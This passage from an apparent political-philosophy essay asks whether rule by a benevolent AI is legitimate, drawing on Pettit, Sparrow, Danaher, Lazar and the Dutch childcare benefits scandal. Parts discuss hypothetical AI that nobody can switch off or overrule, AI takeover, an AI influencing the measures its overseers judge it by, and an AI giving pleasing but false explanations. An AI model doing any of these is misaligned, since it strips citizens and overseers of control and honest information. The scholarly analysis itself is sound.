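The entries for the managed society need some qualification because its AI reads complaints. Suppose 200,000 people agree to complain about the closure of rural clinics, each writes because the others are writing, and the AI reopens the clinics. The campaigners seem to meet Lovett and Zuehl's three conditions for a joint intention, and that intention helped bring about the reopening, so they may be its joint authors. People who merely mention in a survey that they miss their clinic have not acted together, and if the AI responds to them, it is arranging the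 world to suit them. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that people express their intentions when a third party constantly arranges for those intentions to be fulfilled.

### Deferring without any control

A commission also requires trust, and people who trust an AI completely might stop paying attention to what it does. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to arrangements in which citizens must defer blindly, accepting other people's political decisions without any control over them. She applies this objection to proposals for rule by experts and for decisions by small assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Members of such an assembly may resemble the public when they arrive, but after a few weeks of expert evidence they will have changed their minds about some things. The rest of the public has not heard the evidence and has no particular reason to think it would have reached the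 same conclusions.

Lafont accepts that citizens need not decide everything themselves. A patient who follows her doctor's advice isn't deferring blindly if she can ask questions, get a second opinion and refuse the treatment. Voters can similarly leave a great deal to a parliament that they can criticise and replace. Lafont also has a practical reason to distrust shortcuts. Many policies work only if citizens cooperate, and citizens who were left out of the argument may not have changed their minds. If an assembly concluded that people should eat less meat, for example, the result would still depend on what everyone else chose to buy.

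Nardine Alnemr, in *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut*, extends this objection to algorithms that governments already use in areas such as welfare and criminal justice. Officials often assume that these systems are neutral and efficient, so decisions take effect without public debate or scrutiny. Alnemr argues that this gives people less voice in politics and fewer opportunities to take part. She also doubts that other shortcuts can repair the damage. For example, having a small citizens' panel approve a benefits algorithm would not be enough if everyone else still had to accept the panel's verdict without question.

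Lafont's objection is about control, so it still applies to an AI with a very good record. Such a record is evidence about results, and it means that trusting the AI is not foolish. If citizens decide when to rely on the AI, look at its record and sometimes overrule it, they are using their own judgement about whom to trust. Much deference in ordinary life is like this, somewhere between checking everything and accepting everything.

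People could therefore commission an AI and remain authors of how their society works in general, much as British voters can be authors of the health service without having chosen its exact budget. The AI would be the author of many details, as civil servants are now. Citizens would remain authors only if they set the AI's aims, saw the main consequences and could make it change course. The 200,000 people who got their clinics back could not make the AI do anything. It reopened the clinics because it found their complaint persuasive, and it could have ignored them.

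## Whether a kind AI ruler would still be a master

The campaigners who got their clinics back had a ruler that was willing to listen. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a slave is unfree even if his master listens and grants nearly everything he asks for. Pettit's explanation seems to apply to anyone whose ruler could have refused without fearing the consequences.

### The kindly master

Suppose a slave's master is fond of him and never interferes. The slave chooses his own work, marries whom he likes and travels when he wants to. Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that he still has very little freedom, because he does all these things with his master's permission. He would be as free as anyone if freedom meant only that nobody stops you. But it could all end tomorrow if the master falls ill or loses money at cards. The slave knows this, so he tries to stay in his master's favour.

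Pettit was reviving an old republican tradition in which freedom is the absence of domination. He says one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the interferer alone decides on it and nothing forces him to respect the interests and opinions of the people he affects. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", so the test became whether the people affected control the interference.

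He gives an example of interference without domination. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your alcohol cabinet and make him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he refuses to hand it over tonight, he is interfering on your terms. If he had taken the key without asking because he was worried about your health, he would be dominating you, even if he was right to worry.

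### What popular control requires

A state that protects you from your neighbours needs police and courts, and it could use them against you. Pettit's solution is for the people to control the state. In *Democratic control* (2013), a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*, he argues that they do so only if they have a certain kind of influence, and if it pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. He sets three conditions on this influence:

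- It must be *individualised*. Each citizen has an equal share, and individuals or groups can contest decisions, so that the majority can't do whatever it likes to them.
- It must be *unconditioned*, which means that it doesn't depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. Pettit thinks this requires people who are ready to resist by voting, protesting, disobeying and, in the last resort, overthrowing the government.
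- It must be *efficacious*, or strong enough that someone who dislikes a decision can put it down to bad luck. If the council builds an incinerator near your house, you should have no reason to think that somebody has it in for you.

In the managed society, complaints have some influence, and the AI may well make decisions on grounds that everyone finds acceptable. But this influence lasts only as long as the AI chooses to take notice of the complaints.

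Elections are not essential on Pettit's account, as Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, so Pettit's objection to the managed society isn't that it lacks them. A government might learn what people want from their searches and social media posts as accurately as from their votes, and turn this into policy in a way that gave everyone equal influence. If the people were also ready to resist a government that cheated, they would have the control Pettit requires. An AI that predicts everyone's votes could provide all of this except the people's power to make it obey.

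### Pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that computers might take control, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this have focused on making such machines friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not solve the problem. A friendly AI could still take away our freedom, just as a kind owner who gives a dog the run of the house can stop allowing it.

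Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, acting as an executive and not a legislature. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This requires that the government justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens be able to stop it if they aren't convinced. A superintelligent AI could easily provide the justification, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could stop it, because people who write about superintelligence generally assume it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

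This assumption is important to Sparrow's argument, but it does not apply to every AI that could govern. A system could be excellent at setting taxes and placing hospitals and still be unable to stop people from switching it off. Sparrow's conclusion concerns an AI that nobody can overrule. Bales (2024) makes a related argument in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people even if they never used their power. This argument also concerns AI that nobody can overrule.

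Designers might instead try to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom, but replies that if such an AI *did* want to harm us, it could, so we would still depend on what it wanted. To preserve our freedom, designers would have to make it impossible for the AI ever to want to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and thinks a permanent limit would be risky because it would fix the AI's idea of our interests even if that idea were wrong.

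According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that an internal obstacle can prevent domination if it is disabling, as a phobia is, but he thinks a moral conviction isn't enough because people can abandon their convictions. On this view, whether a benevolent AI ruler would still be a master depends largely on whether its benevolence would be more like a phobia or a conviction.

Even an AI with a phobia of harming people would raise some taxes and close some clinics, and it would decide which ones. The friend who takes your key out of concern for your health isn't trying to harm you either. Pettit would object that the AI interferes on its own terms instead of yours, even if its kindness is guaranteed.

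Sparrow still allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that we should see the prospect as a threat, not a promise.

### Whether an AI has a will

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automated systems cannot dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because they have neither wills nor intentions. An AI might then be more like a flood than a master. A flood can destroy your house, but it doesn't dominate you, because it has no will for you to depend on. Replacing an official with an automated system should therefore make people freer. An official might be in a bad mood or expect you to be polite, but your manners make no difference to a camera that issues speeding tickets.

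Sparks and Jayaram limit this claim to systems that administer and enforce the law. They also argue that people can't sensibly blame or resent an automated process, though in a footnote they except highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote from their concerns. Such an AI would seem to be an exception to their claim about domination too, since that claim depends on automated systems having no will. The AI in the managed society is much closer to that exception, because it sets tax rates, weighs complaints against other uses of the money and sometimes changes its mind. It may have no feelings about any of this. But if it would close the clinics again if its judgement changed, and nobody could stop it, then people depend on its judgement much as the slave depends on his master's.

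Suppose a town replaced its rent officers with a fixed formula that capped every rent at 30% of the average local income. The formula would have no will, but the people who wrote it would, and they would have made the political decision. An AI that could make such decisions itself, and revise them as the town changed, would have something much more like a will. So the objection that an AI has no will works best for systems that carry out decisions, rather than for systems that govern.

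Some philosophers think domination doesn't require a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram discuss an example from Dorothea Gädeke, in which an armed mugger waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone, but he would face punishment if he attacked a man. Gädeke argues that only the women are dominated, because society gives them a lower standing, and that this would be true even if no mugger ever entered the park. On her view, people's standing under AI rule would matter much more than whether the AI had a will.

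### A ruler that will probably never turn

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that the mere possibility of interference makes anyone unfree. They think its likelihood matters. A slave whose master might whip him for insolence is less free because he probably cannot both insult his master and go unpunished. As Goldwater notes, they concede that the slave's unfreedom therefore depends on the facts of the case. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but prefers to live alone. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours but doesn't make them any less free.

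Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers why the two views might often agree about how free people are. They may describe the same thing in different words, or unchecked power and actual interference may usually go together. Under human masters, the two usually have gone together. A reliably kind AI would have unchecked power without interfering, so the choice between the two views would make a practical difference.

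Suppose there are 100 choices that matter to you, such as where to live, whom to marry and what to publish. An elected government forbids two of them and can be relied on not to forbid any more. An AI ruler forbids none, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will turn against people as soon as it takes power and forbid all 100. The comparison changes if the AI instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning *every year*, and nobody can remove it once it has turned.

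| Ruler | Choices open to you on average, over 80 years |
|---|---|
| Elected government that forbids two choices | 98 |
| AI with a single 1 in 1,000 chance of turning | 99.9 |
| AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning each year, which nobody can then remove | About 96 |

If freedom depends only on how likely interference is, you are freer under the AI when it has a single chance of turning against you, but less free when it has a new chance every year. The chance in any one year is small, but over 80 years it adds up to nearly 8%. The comparison is too favorable to the elected government, because real ones sometimes become dictatorships. Even so, someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference has a strong reason to want a ruler that people can remove.

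Pettit thinks all three rows leave out what matters, which is that you depend on the AI's will in all 100 choices, whether its chance of turning against you is one in a thousand or one in a billion. His main argument is that if a lower probability made people freer, a slave could free himself by flattering his master. That would be absurd, but it is less of a problem for a supporter of AI rule, because flattery presumably wouldn't affect a well-built AI.

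The disagreement is hard to settle. If a violent husband reforms, his wife can go out in the evening without being afraid, and it seems perverse to deny that she is freer. But she would still want a law that protected her if he changed back. Carter could say she wants the law because it makes violence even less likely, while Pettit would say she wants her safety not to depend on her husband's character. Christian List and Laura Valentini have tried to defend a position midway between the two, sharing Pettit's belief that the mere possibility of constraint can make people unfree. Carter and Shnayderman criticise this position as untenable in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*.

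The probability view is a better guide to how worried the inhabitants of the managed society should be. But it gives them no grounds for complaint if the AI is certain never to turn against them. Anyone who still objects to such an AI must either accept Pettit's view or base the objection on something other than interference.

### The neighbours could do it too

Simpson accepts Pettit's description of domination for the sake of argument, then tries to show that nobody could ever escape it. In one of his examples, a slave has three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. All three are currently benevolent, but Simpson argues that the slave is still at their mercy because he would be in danger if two of them changed their minds.

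He compares this to the position of a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. In the past, villagers have lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village now rejects caste, and the man draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions protect him. If the master's good intentions don't make the slave free, it is hard to see why the villagers' should free this man.

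Pettit cannot easily deny that groups have this kind of power, because he relies on it himself. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, but many citizens can do it together, just as people on a beach can form a chain to rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. But if the people are strong enough to resist the state, some of them are strong enough to attack any individual. Simpson concludes that everyone is always under the domination of either the state or the people. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit reject his conclusion that republican freedom is self-defeating. (This is Frank Lovett, not the Lovett who wrote with Zuehl.)

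One possible reply is that a group that hasn't formed is only a potential master. Pettit says something similar about organisations that might become powerful if anyone founded them. Simpson finds this unconvincing because a mob can form in minutes. There is still a difference of degree. Your neighbours would have to agree on a plan to attack you, and some might refuse or warn you, while an AI that already runs the police would not have to persuade anyone.

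Simpson's solution is to give up the demand for external control. He thinks we can be free while relying on other people's civic virtue. He also thinks we have no alternative, since no institution can prevent every possible mob. A supporter of AI rule could reply that if it is reasonable to rely on the virtue of millions of strangers, many of whom are not very virtuous, it might be more reasonable to rely on an AI that has behaved well in every test.

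But neighbours usually depend on each other's restraint, and if one becomes a bully, the others can join together against him. In the managed society, people depend on an AI that doesn't depend on them. Objecting to that one-sided dependence looks like a complaint about inequality.

### Having no superiors

Niko Kolodny, who denies that voters author their laws, thinks that slavery was wrong because of its inequality. As Simpson reports the idea, a slave who knows his master will never interfere has no reason to flatter him, but their relationship is still corrupt because the slave ranks below the master.

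In "Rule Over None II" (2014), Kolodny bases democracy on people's claim not to be anyone's social inferior. One way to become someone's superior is to have greater power or authority over them. Another is to have a title or a skin colour that makes other people treat your interests as more important. Law is a particularly serious form of power because it is backed by force and hard to avoid. If some people have more opportunity than others to influence the law, they rank above the others in an important respect. Kolodny concludes that everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence it.

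This explains why a vote could matter even though it almost never decides an election. Your vote gives you hardly any control over the law, but it should count as much as a duke's or a billionaire's. However, a billionaire who can buy television stations has much more opportunity to influence the law than you do, so Kolodny's argument also condemns many existing democracies.

Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He thinks justice requires *public equality*, meaning that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see. People disagree about taxes and schools, and their judgements tend to favour their own interests and experience, often without their noticing. Landlords who sincerely believe that rent control does more harm than good may be right, but tenants have some reason to be suspicious. If only landlords could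 vote, tenants could reasonably conclude that their interests came second. Christiano argues that when people disagree like this, only giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see.

Kolodny and Christiano don't assume that everyone's judgement is equally good. They deny that better judgement entitles anyone to rank above other people in deciding which laws everyone will live under. Dean Ball made the same point about his neighbour but didn't explain it this way.

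Both philosophers are mainly concerned with people who rank above other people, so their arguments don't straightforwardly apply to an AI. The AI doesn't own flats, so tenants have less reason to suspect it of bias than to suspect landlords. Christiano's demand for visible equality is harder for the AI to meet. Under Budget A, the third group rates its life 1 while everyone else rates theirs 9. The AI could truthfully tell members of that group that it had counted each point of their happiness as much as anyone else's. They might find that hard to believe, and whether they could check it would depend on how well they understood the AI's decisions.

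### Fewer human bosses

Sparks and Jayaram think that people who want a society without superiors should welcome automation. Democratic laws have to give officials some discretion. Even if all citizens had an equal say in a law that lets police search anyone they reasonably suspect, for example, the officer on the street would still decide whether to search you. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who has been searched this way will know the feeling of being under someone else's power. An automated system can apply a bad rule or misinterpret one, but it can't act in bad faith, because it has no purposes of its own.

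Sparks and Jayaram also use an argument of Kolodny's. If the aim is to avoid having superiors, people don't need influence as long as nobody has more of it than anyone else. A lottery for military service meets this condition, and so, in a way, do inherited laws. Nobody living wrote them, and nobody ranks below the dead, because people have no continuing social relations with the dead. Kolodny writes favourably about this feature of old laws. Sparks and Jayaram think automation extends the same benefit to enforcing the law, which the dead can't do.

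Their proposal is more modest than AI rule, because elected representatives would still make the laws. They think automation reduces domination only if those representatives, or people they authorise, introduce the system, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if it considers only factors that everyone can accept. The managed society has no representatives, and people in it can only complain.

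But their reasoning seems to apply to legislators as well as officials. Legislators have more discretion than police officers, and a larger share of power than the people they represent. An unemployed immigrant may have to please a caseworker, a border official and a housing officer, and also live under laws that other people's representatives wrote. An AI that replaced all of them would free her from many minor masters, and if a superior has to be a person, she would have none left in government. Pettit would call this a loss, because she would have exchanged many masters for a single one that nobody controls, though she might prefer it.

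### The people behind the machine

This benefit disappears if the AI has human masters. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The bank's customers no longer depend on the mood of a loan officer. But if they have no influence over the bank and can't challenge its decisions, the algorithm just applies the bankers' wishes more consistently.

People still gain something from living under a general rule, even if powerful people wrote it for their own benefit. Sparks and Jayaram quote Frank Lovett, who argues that people under public rules know where they stand and can make plans without currying favour. But this only holds if the rules are general and public. Someone who can give a capable AI instructions in ordinary language could tell it to delay one family's permits, and outsiders might never find out.

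The managed society assumes that no clique *secretly* directs the AI, but a company could still openly have the right to update it. The kind master would then be partly a group of people. Suppose 40 engineers can change the AI's instructions for a country of 10 million. They are public-spirited and have used this power only to correct errors. By Pettit's test, they dominate the whole country because they could restrict people's choices, even though they haven't. By Kolodny's test, they are everyone else's superiors, even if nobody else knows their names.

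Not everyone who works on the AI has this kind of power. An engineer who helped train it and then retired may have greatly influenced its values, but if she can no longer change them, she is in much the same position as someone who wrote an old law. The owner can decide whom the AI serves and what they pay, unless the law prevents this. The people who can instruct the AI have the most direct power, whether or not they built or own it.

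Sparrow suspects that money has affected how people think about this. He notes that founders of large technology companies have funded some organisations working on friendly AI, and that researchers who accepted Pettit's view might have to question their funders' power too. This doesn't show that the researchers are mistaken. But it does matter who controls the companies, because an AI that obeys its owners can be benevolent only to the extent that they allow it.

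Locking the system so that nobody could alter it would remove the engineers' power. The system would then place no person above any other, but nobody could correct its mistakes or change its goals. Alternatively, the whole population could vote on changes to the system. This would remove the hidden rulers without making the AI's instructions permanent, but the people would then have the final say, so the managed society would have become a democracy in which the AI served as a very capable civil service.

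### Being equally powerless

Suppose the builders really have locked the system, so that 10 million people have no power over it. If a mayor took the vote away from everyone on the east side of a town, those residents would lose their influence and also learn that they rank below their neighbours on the west side. When an AI takes the vote away from everybody, nobody learns that they rank below their neighbours. If undemocratic government is wrong only because some people rank above others, the locked version of the managed society fixes the problem.

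This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects AI rule on egalitarian grounds alone. One reply is that equality requires more than the absence of superiors. Sparks and Jayaram quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks egalitarians also want people to live together in a democratic community. They suggest that part of such a community is being able to judge the people who judge you. A defendant can blame a harsh judge and expect the judge to feel it. He can criticise a sentencing program, but there isn't much point in resenting it. He could blame its designer, but she can often say that she didn't foresee his case.

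Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how important this is. They imagine a marriage in which both partners have equal influence but neither is open to the other's resentment, and think it lacks something essential. But they point out that a society isn't a marriage. Many people would gladly give up the chance to resent a judge in return for a fairer sentence.

People could also be inferior to the AI itself. Sparks and Jayaram don't think anyone can be the social inferior of an automated system, which seems right for a speed camera. But Sparrow thinks people would be the inferiors of a superintelligence, as pets are of their owners. He uses Pettit's *eyeball test*, under which free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test by trying to please the AI, much as dogs try to please us.

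If the AI is indifferent to flattery, people would have no reason to grovel, though they might still adapt to it in less obvious ways. The clinic campaigners may have wanted to keep the places where their children were born, but if they learned that the AI responds mainly to estimates of lives saved, they would write about those instead. Lobbyists do this with ministers too. But voters who get tired of making their case in a minister's terms can replace her with someone who shares their own.

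The campaign also shows that people in the managed society may not be equally powerless. If the AI responds to good arguments, people who write well will have more influence. If it instead counts how many people want something, it is close to running a referendum whose result it can disregard.

Even perfect equality would not answer Pettit's complaint about the kindly master, which is that those subject to one have no control over the rules. Suppose four adult sisters live with their mother, who makes sensible rules and applies them to all four in the same way. None of the sisters has more say than the others, but the eldest is 40 and still needs permission to stay out late. It wouldn't help to tell her that her sisters need permission too, because she would still have no control over the rules.

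## Whether citizens must be able to understand and challenge decisions

People might mind a restriction less if whoever imposed it explained it and listened to objections. Governments do this when they publish reasons for their decisions and let people appeal. An AI could do this too, unless its decisions depended on reasoning that nobody could follow.

### Danaher's argument

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that government by algorithm can lose legitimacy in this way even when it works well. He is less concerned about machines seizing power than about officials coming to depend on algorithms because they are fast and accurate. He also sets aside the common complaint that these systems collect personal data in secret. People might know that a system exists and still have no idea how it reaches its conclusions. He argues:

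1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. The more governments rely on algorithms, the less people can take part in decisions or understand them.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Instrumentalists will reject premise 1. Danaher replies that if only outcomes mattered, a court could justifiably mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. He admits that an instrumentalist could count the witnesses' suffering as a bad outcome. He also doesn't think that only procedure matters, so he wants to weigh the loss of understanding against any improvement in results. His argument therefore gives a reason to object to opaque government, but leaves open whether better results could sometimes outweigh it.

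It is hard to say how much people need to understand. Suppose a tax office uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit. Danaher thinks it isn't enough to tell taxpayers that the algorithm picks the people most likely to evade tax. If the state respects taxpayers as equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the algorithm uses, though they don't need every technical detail.

Danaher supports premise 2 with the example of Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free shelf. Workers understand that this saves space, but a novel may end up next to a frying pan, and nobody can find anything without the software. Danaher expects public decisions to become similarly hard to understand, because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that their own programmers often can't explain, and each new program depends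 on many others.

Premise 1 combines two demands, and a decision can meet one without the other. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and neither does the electorate in a referendum, yet most people consider both legitimate. A king can clearly explain a decree to subjects who had no part in making it. Perhaps taking part can make up for a lack of reasons, but that would not help the managed society if its AI were opaque, because its inhabitants would also have no part in its decisions.

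### Resisting or keeping up

People could resist these systems by blocking or dismantling them, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged. Danaher doubts that they could do this everywhere, because monitoring technology is now so common that people hardly notice it. His main objection is that they would lose too many of the systems' benefits. Understaffed tax offices, for example, can use algorithms to find evasion they would otherwise miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. Danaher also discusses Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the people uneasy about automation are those who benefit from that bias. He doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build biases into code.

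The alternative is to accommodate the systems by keeping them and helping people to keep up. Danaher examines four proposals of this kind.

| Proposal | Why Danaher doubts it |
|---|---|
| Have humans review the algorithm's decisions | Some are too complex to review, and only experts could review the rest |
| Improve people's minds with drugs or implants | Some algorithms would still be beyond the cleverest humans |
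| Let citizens record and monitor officials | Recordings don't explain how an algorithm used its data |
| Give everyone a personal AI, or merge people with AI | People would depend on whoever built the assistant, and merging is speculative |

European law has included a version of human review since 1995. Danaher thinks such review might work if combined with human enhancement. The law would limit governments to algorithms that the best-informed people could understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to the same level of understanding. But he isn't confident that anyone could develop the enhancement technology and share it widely in time.

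A personal assistant looks more practical now than it did in 2016, since anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule. Danaher worried that people would defer to such an assistant, citing evidence from chess. Teams of humans and computers were then playing the best chess, though top players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. But chess players, like Arneson's climbers, already agree on the aim, while a tenant who asks her assistant about a housing plan may still be deciding whether she wants it. Danaher's worry about who builds the assistant is more serious, particularly if the same company built the system that made the decision.

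### Whether an AI owes anyone reasons

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks Danaher oversimplifies. He agrees that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but says it does so only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own obligations. Algorithmic rulers don't seem to have those obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, so anyone who considers rule by algorithm illegitimate needs a new argument.

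If a minister closes a school and refuses to say why, she wrongs the parents, because she owes them an explanation. If Volkov is right, an AI that did the same might be more like a flood, which doesn't owe anyone an explanation, just as it doesn't dominate anyone.

But somebody must have put the AI in charge, and Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, places the duty to explain on people who use computer systems to govern. He argues that good aims aren't enough to justify power over others. Reasonably competent members of a community must also be able to work out whether they are governed legitimately and with proper authority, which they can't do unless the powerful explain their decisions. A government therefore owes an explanation of its visa system to the whole political community, not only to the applicants it refuses.

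This answers Volkov as long as people still run the system, since a tax office can't escape its duties by buying software. It is less clear who would have the duty in a managed society whose builders had locked the system and died. Perhaps the builders wronged later generations by leaving them a ruler that owed them nothing. But if the AI explained its decisions anyway, those generations would lack only the right to insist on an explanation.

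Another objection, which seems right, is that a government may be legitimate even if its citizens can't tell, just as a will can be valid even if the heirs can't check the signature. But heirs who suspected a forgery would still want a court to examine the will, and citizens have a similar reason to want Lazar's explanations.

According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar wants those explanations to show what rules a system follows, whether its training data are appropriate evidence, whether its process is robust, and whether it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Publishing many documents may not achieve this. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published about 160 pages on the model and its risks. Lazar found them valuable, but they also showed how many layers of training and software could account for any one output, and OpenAI kept the training data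 secret.

Lazar's requirement resembles the older idea of *public justification*, which holds that rulers need reasons all reasonable people could accept. Estlund's test is one version. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe John Rawls's version, in which power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and the constitution's defenders must rely on common sense and uncontroversial science.

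Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that each AI system should have to be justified, as well as the law that authorises it. Rawls's focus on constitutional essentials might suggest that justifying the law is enough. But legislators can't foresee everything a system will become, and having to justify the system makes its operators spell out its goals.

### When nobody could follow the reasons

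All these accounts assume that people could follow an explanation if given one. Rost argues that theories of government from Rawls to Pettit take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, because so far they always have.

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. The program's reasoning was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, not because it was especially sophisticated. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. More openness would have solved the opacity. But openness wouldn't help if a much more capable AI relied on kinds of thinking that humans can't do. Rost adds that forcing such an AI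 to think in ways we could follow might remove the advantage that made people want it.

He may be exaggerating the difficulty, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose an AI has to assign 500 children to 20 schools. Ignoring limits on places at each school, there are about 10⁶⁵⁰ ways to do it, and no human could follow the search. But parents can check that the new plan cuts the average journey from 40 minutes to 25 and keeps siblings together. They can't confirm that no better plan exists, but human planners couldn't have promised that either. It would be much harder to check a claim that closing a hospital will save 300 lives over ten years.

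People might judge an AI by its record instead, as legislators do with central banks. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates, but they can see whether the bank has met its inflation target, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else. These checks still work if the bank's reasoning is obscure. Rost expects them all to fail together when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance. The AI might also understand the measures of success better than its overseers do and be able to influence those measures. It would be hard to know what would have happened without the AI.

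Rost admits that taking his standards from democratic theory could seem to rig the test. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the accountability standard. An instrumentalist could still say that we need different standards if an excellent ruler fails these merely because it is too clever for us to understand. Rost leaves open whether anyone could devise them without giving up commitments central to democracy.

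### Seeing the rule, following the reasons, contesting and holding responsible

People often use "accountability" to mean several things at once. Suppose an AI takes away a taxi driver's licence because it predicts he will cause a serious crash.

| What the driver may want | In his case | Could an AI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| To see the rule | Drivers lose their licence if their risk of causing a serious crash is above 2% a year | Yes |
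| To follow the reasons | His eyesight has worsened and he has had two near misses | Often |
| To contest the decision | He can show that another driver caused both near misses | Partly |
| To hold someone responsible | He wants compensation, and he wants whoever made the mistake to lose their position | Compensation only, unless people can replace the AI |

The driver may get some of these without the others. He could know about the 2% rule but never learn why his own risk was so high. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who don't understand a decision can't meaningfully challenge it. He can't dispute the near misses if nobody has told him they counted. Everyone else loses out too, because complaints reveal faults in the system.

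An AI could run an appeals service that was free, worked in any language and took an hour. Even an AI that decided 500,000 cases and got 99% of them right would get 5,000 wrong, and many of the people affected would know facts about their own case that it didn't have. But if the same AI heard the appeals, it might correct the facts and keep its rule. A driver who thought 2% was too strict could ask it to change the rule, but he would need someone independent with the power to overrule it if it refused.

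Holding an AI responsible is harder still. People who controlled an AI could replace it with a different one, so Rost isn't quite right that replacing staff has no equivalent when the decision-maker isn't a person. In the managed society, people can't replace the AI, so the most the driver could get is an apology and a payment of whatever amount the AI decided.

### An explanation that people accept

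Few people want a full account of every decision, so any workable system will simplify its explanations. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, focuses on whether people believe power is rightful. He cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authorities explain them. Where an AI can't explain every decision, he suggests publishing stable principles about what it will and won't do, sending short, plain-language letters about serious decisions, and giving people a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered.

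These suggestions are sensible, but people can accept a bad explanation. Lazar gives the example of followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who no doubt feel that they understand American politics. A capable AI could learn which explanations satisfy people, and those explanations might be false.

Suppose the driver's letter gives his eyesight as the reason for his risk score. He buys glasses, but the score barely changes because it depended mostly on where he lives. The letter misled him, even though it was clear and polite. A doctor who tells a patient that an artery is blocked also leaves out nearly everything she knows, but what she says is true and helps the patient decide whether to have surgery.

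Lazar holds that an explanation's content should depend on what its audience needs it for. Citizens need to find mistakes and decide whether to object. A simplified explanation is therefore good enough if it names the factors that actually determined the decision and tells people enough to challenge their use. Citizens can't check this by themselves, so somebody independent would have to test whether changing those factors would change the decision. Citizens can rely on that person's work without deferring blindly, as long as the public can question and replace the tester.

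### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay their childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the riskiest applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they had no information about why a score was high. Their review therefore gave parents little protection.

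The authority treated the benefit as all or nothing, so a small error could leave a family with a large debt. A mother who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to return the full €12,000. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could also refuse her a normal repayment plan. Many families fell deep into debt. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the government later recognised more than 30,000.

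Parents didn't know about the risk scores, and when they asked what they had done wrong, they often got no useful answer. Some finally received their files in 2019, with many pages blacked out. Parents had a right to appeal, but the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

It took several institutions to force a correction. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over its treatment of a few hundred families. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of them, kept pursuing their cases, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed what the authority had done. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers, although Omtzigt's party was in the government. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.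 That December a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. In the election two months later, the prime minister's party again won the most seats.

Dutch judges acted faster in a case about a different system for detecting welfare fraud. As *The contractual vacuum* reports, the District Court of The Hague held that the system violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or foreseeable enough.

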